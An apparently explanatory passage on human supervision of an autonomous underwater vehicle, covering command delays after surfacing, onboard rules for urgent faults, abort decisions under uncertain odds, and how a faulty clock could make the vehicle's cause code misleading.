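A well-trained supervisor would know that a normal surfacing lasts no more than 600 seconds, so the vehicle should have dived by the time the report arrives, but they would not know whether it had. If it kept moving at 1.5 metres a second, it could have travelled 1.8 to 5.4 kilometres between the surfacing and the arrival of the command. An abort from the ship is therefore no use against a leak or an imminent collision, so the planner has to give the vehicle its own rules for those.

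For slower problems, the supervisor still has to decide whether to abort. Suppose 19 out of 20 unexpected surfacings are harmless and one is due to a fault. Aborting every time would end 19 missions unnecessarily for each faulty vehicle, while never aborting would leave the faulty one without help. Training can teach the supervisor these odds, but only information from the vehicle can help identify the faulty one.

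A five-bit cause code might be enough if the vehicle recognises the fault. But if a faulty clock made the vehicle surface too early, it could report "position fix due" as usual, and the supervisor would have no reason to abort.
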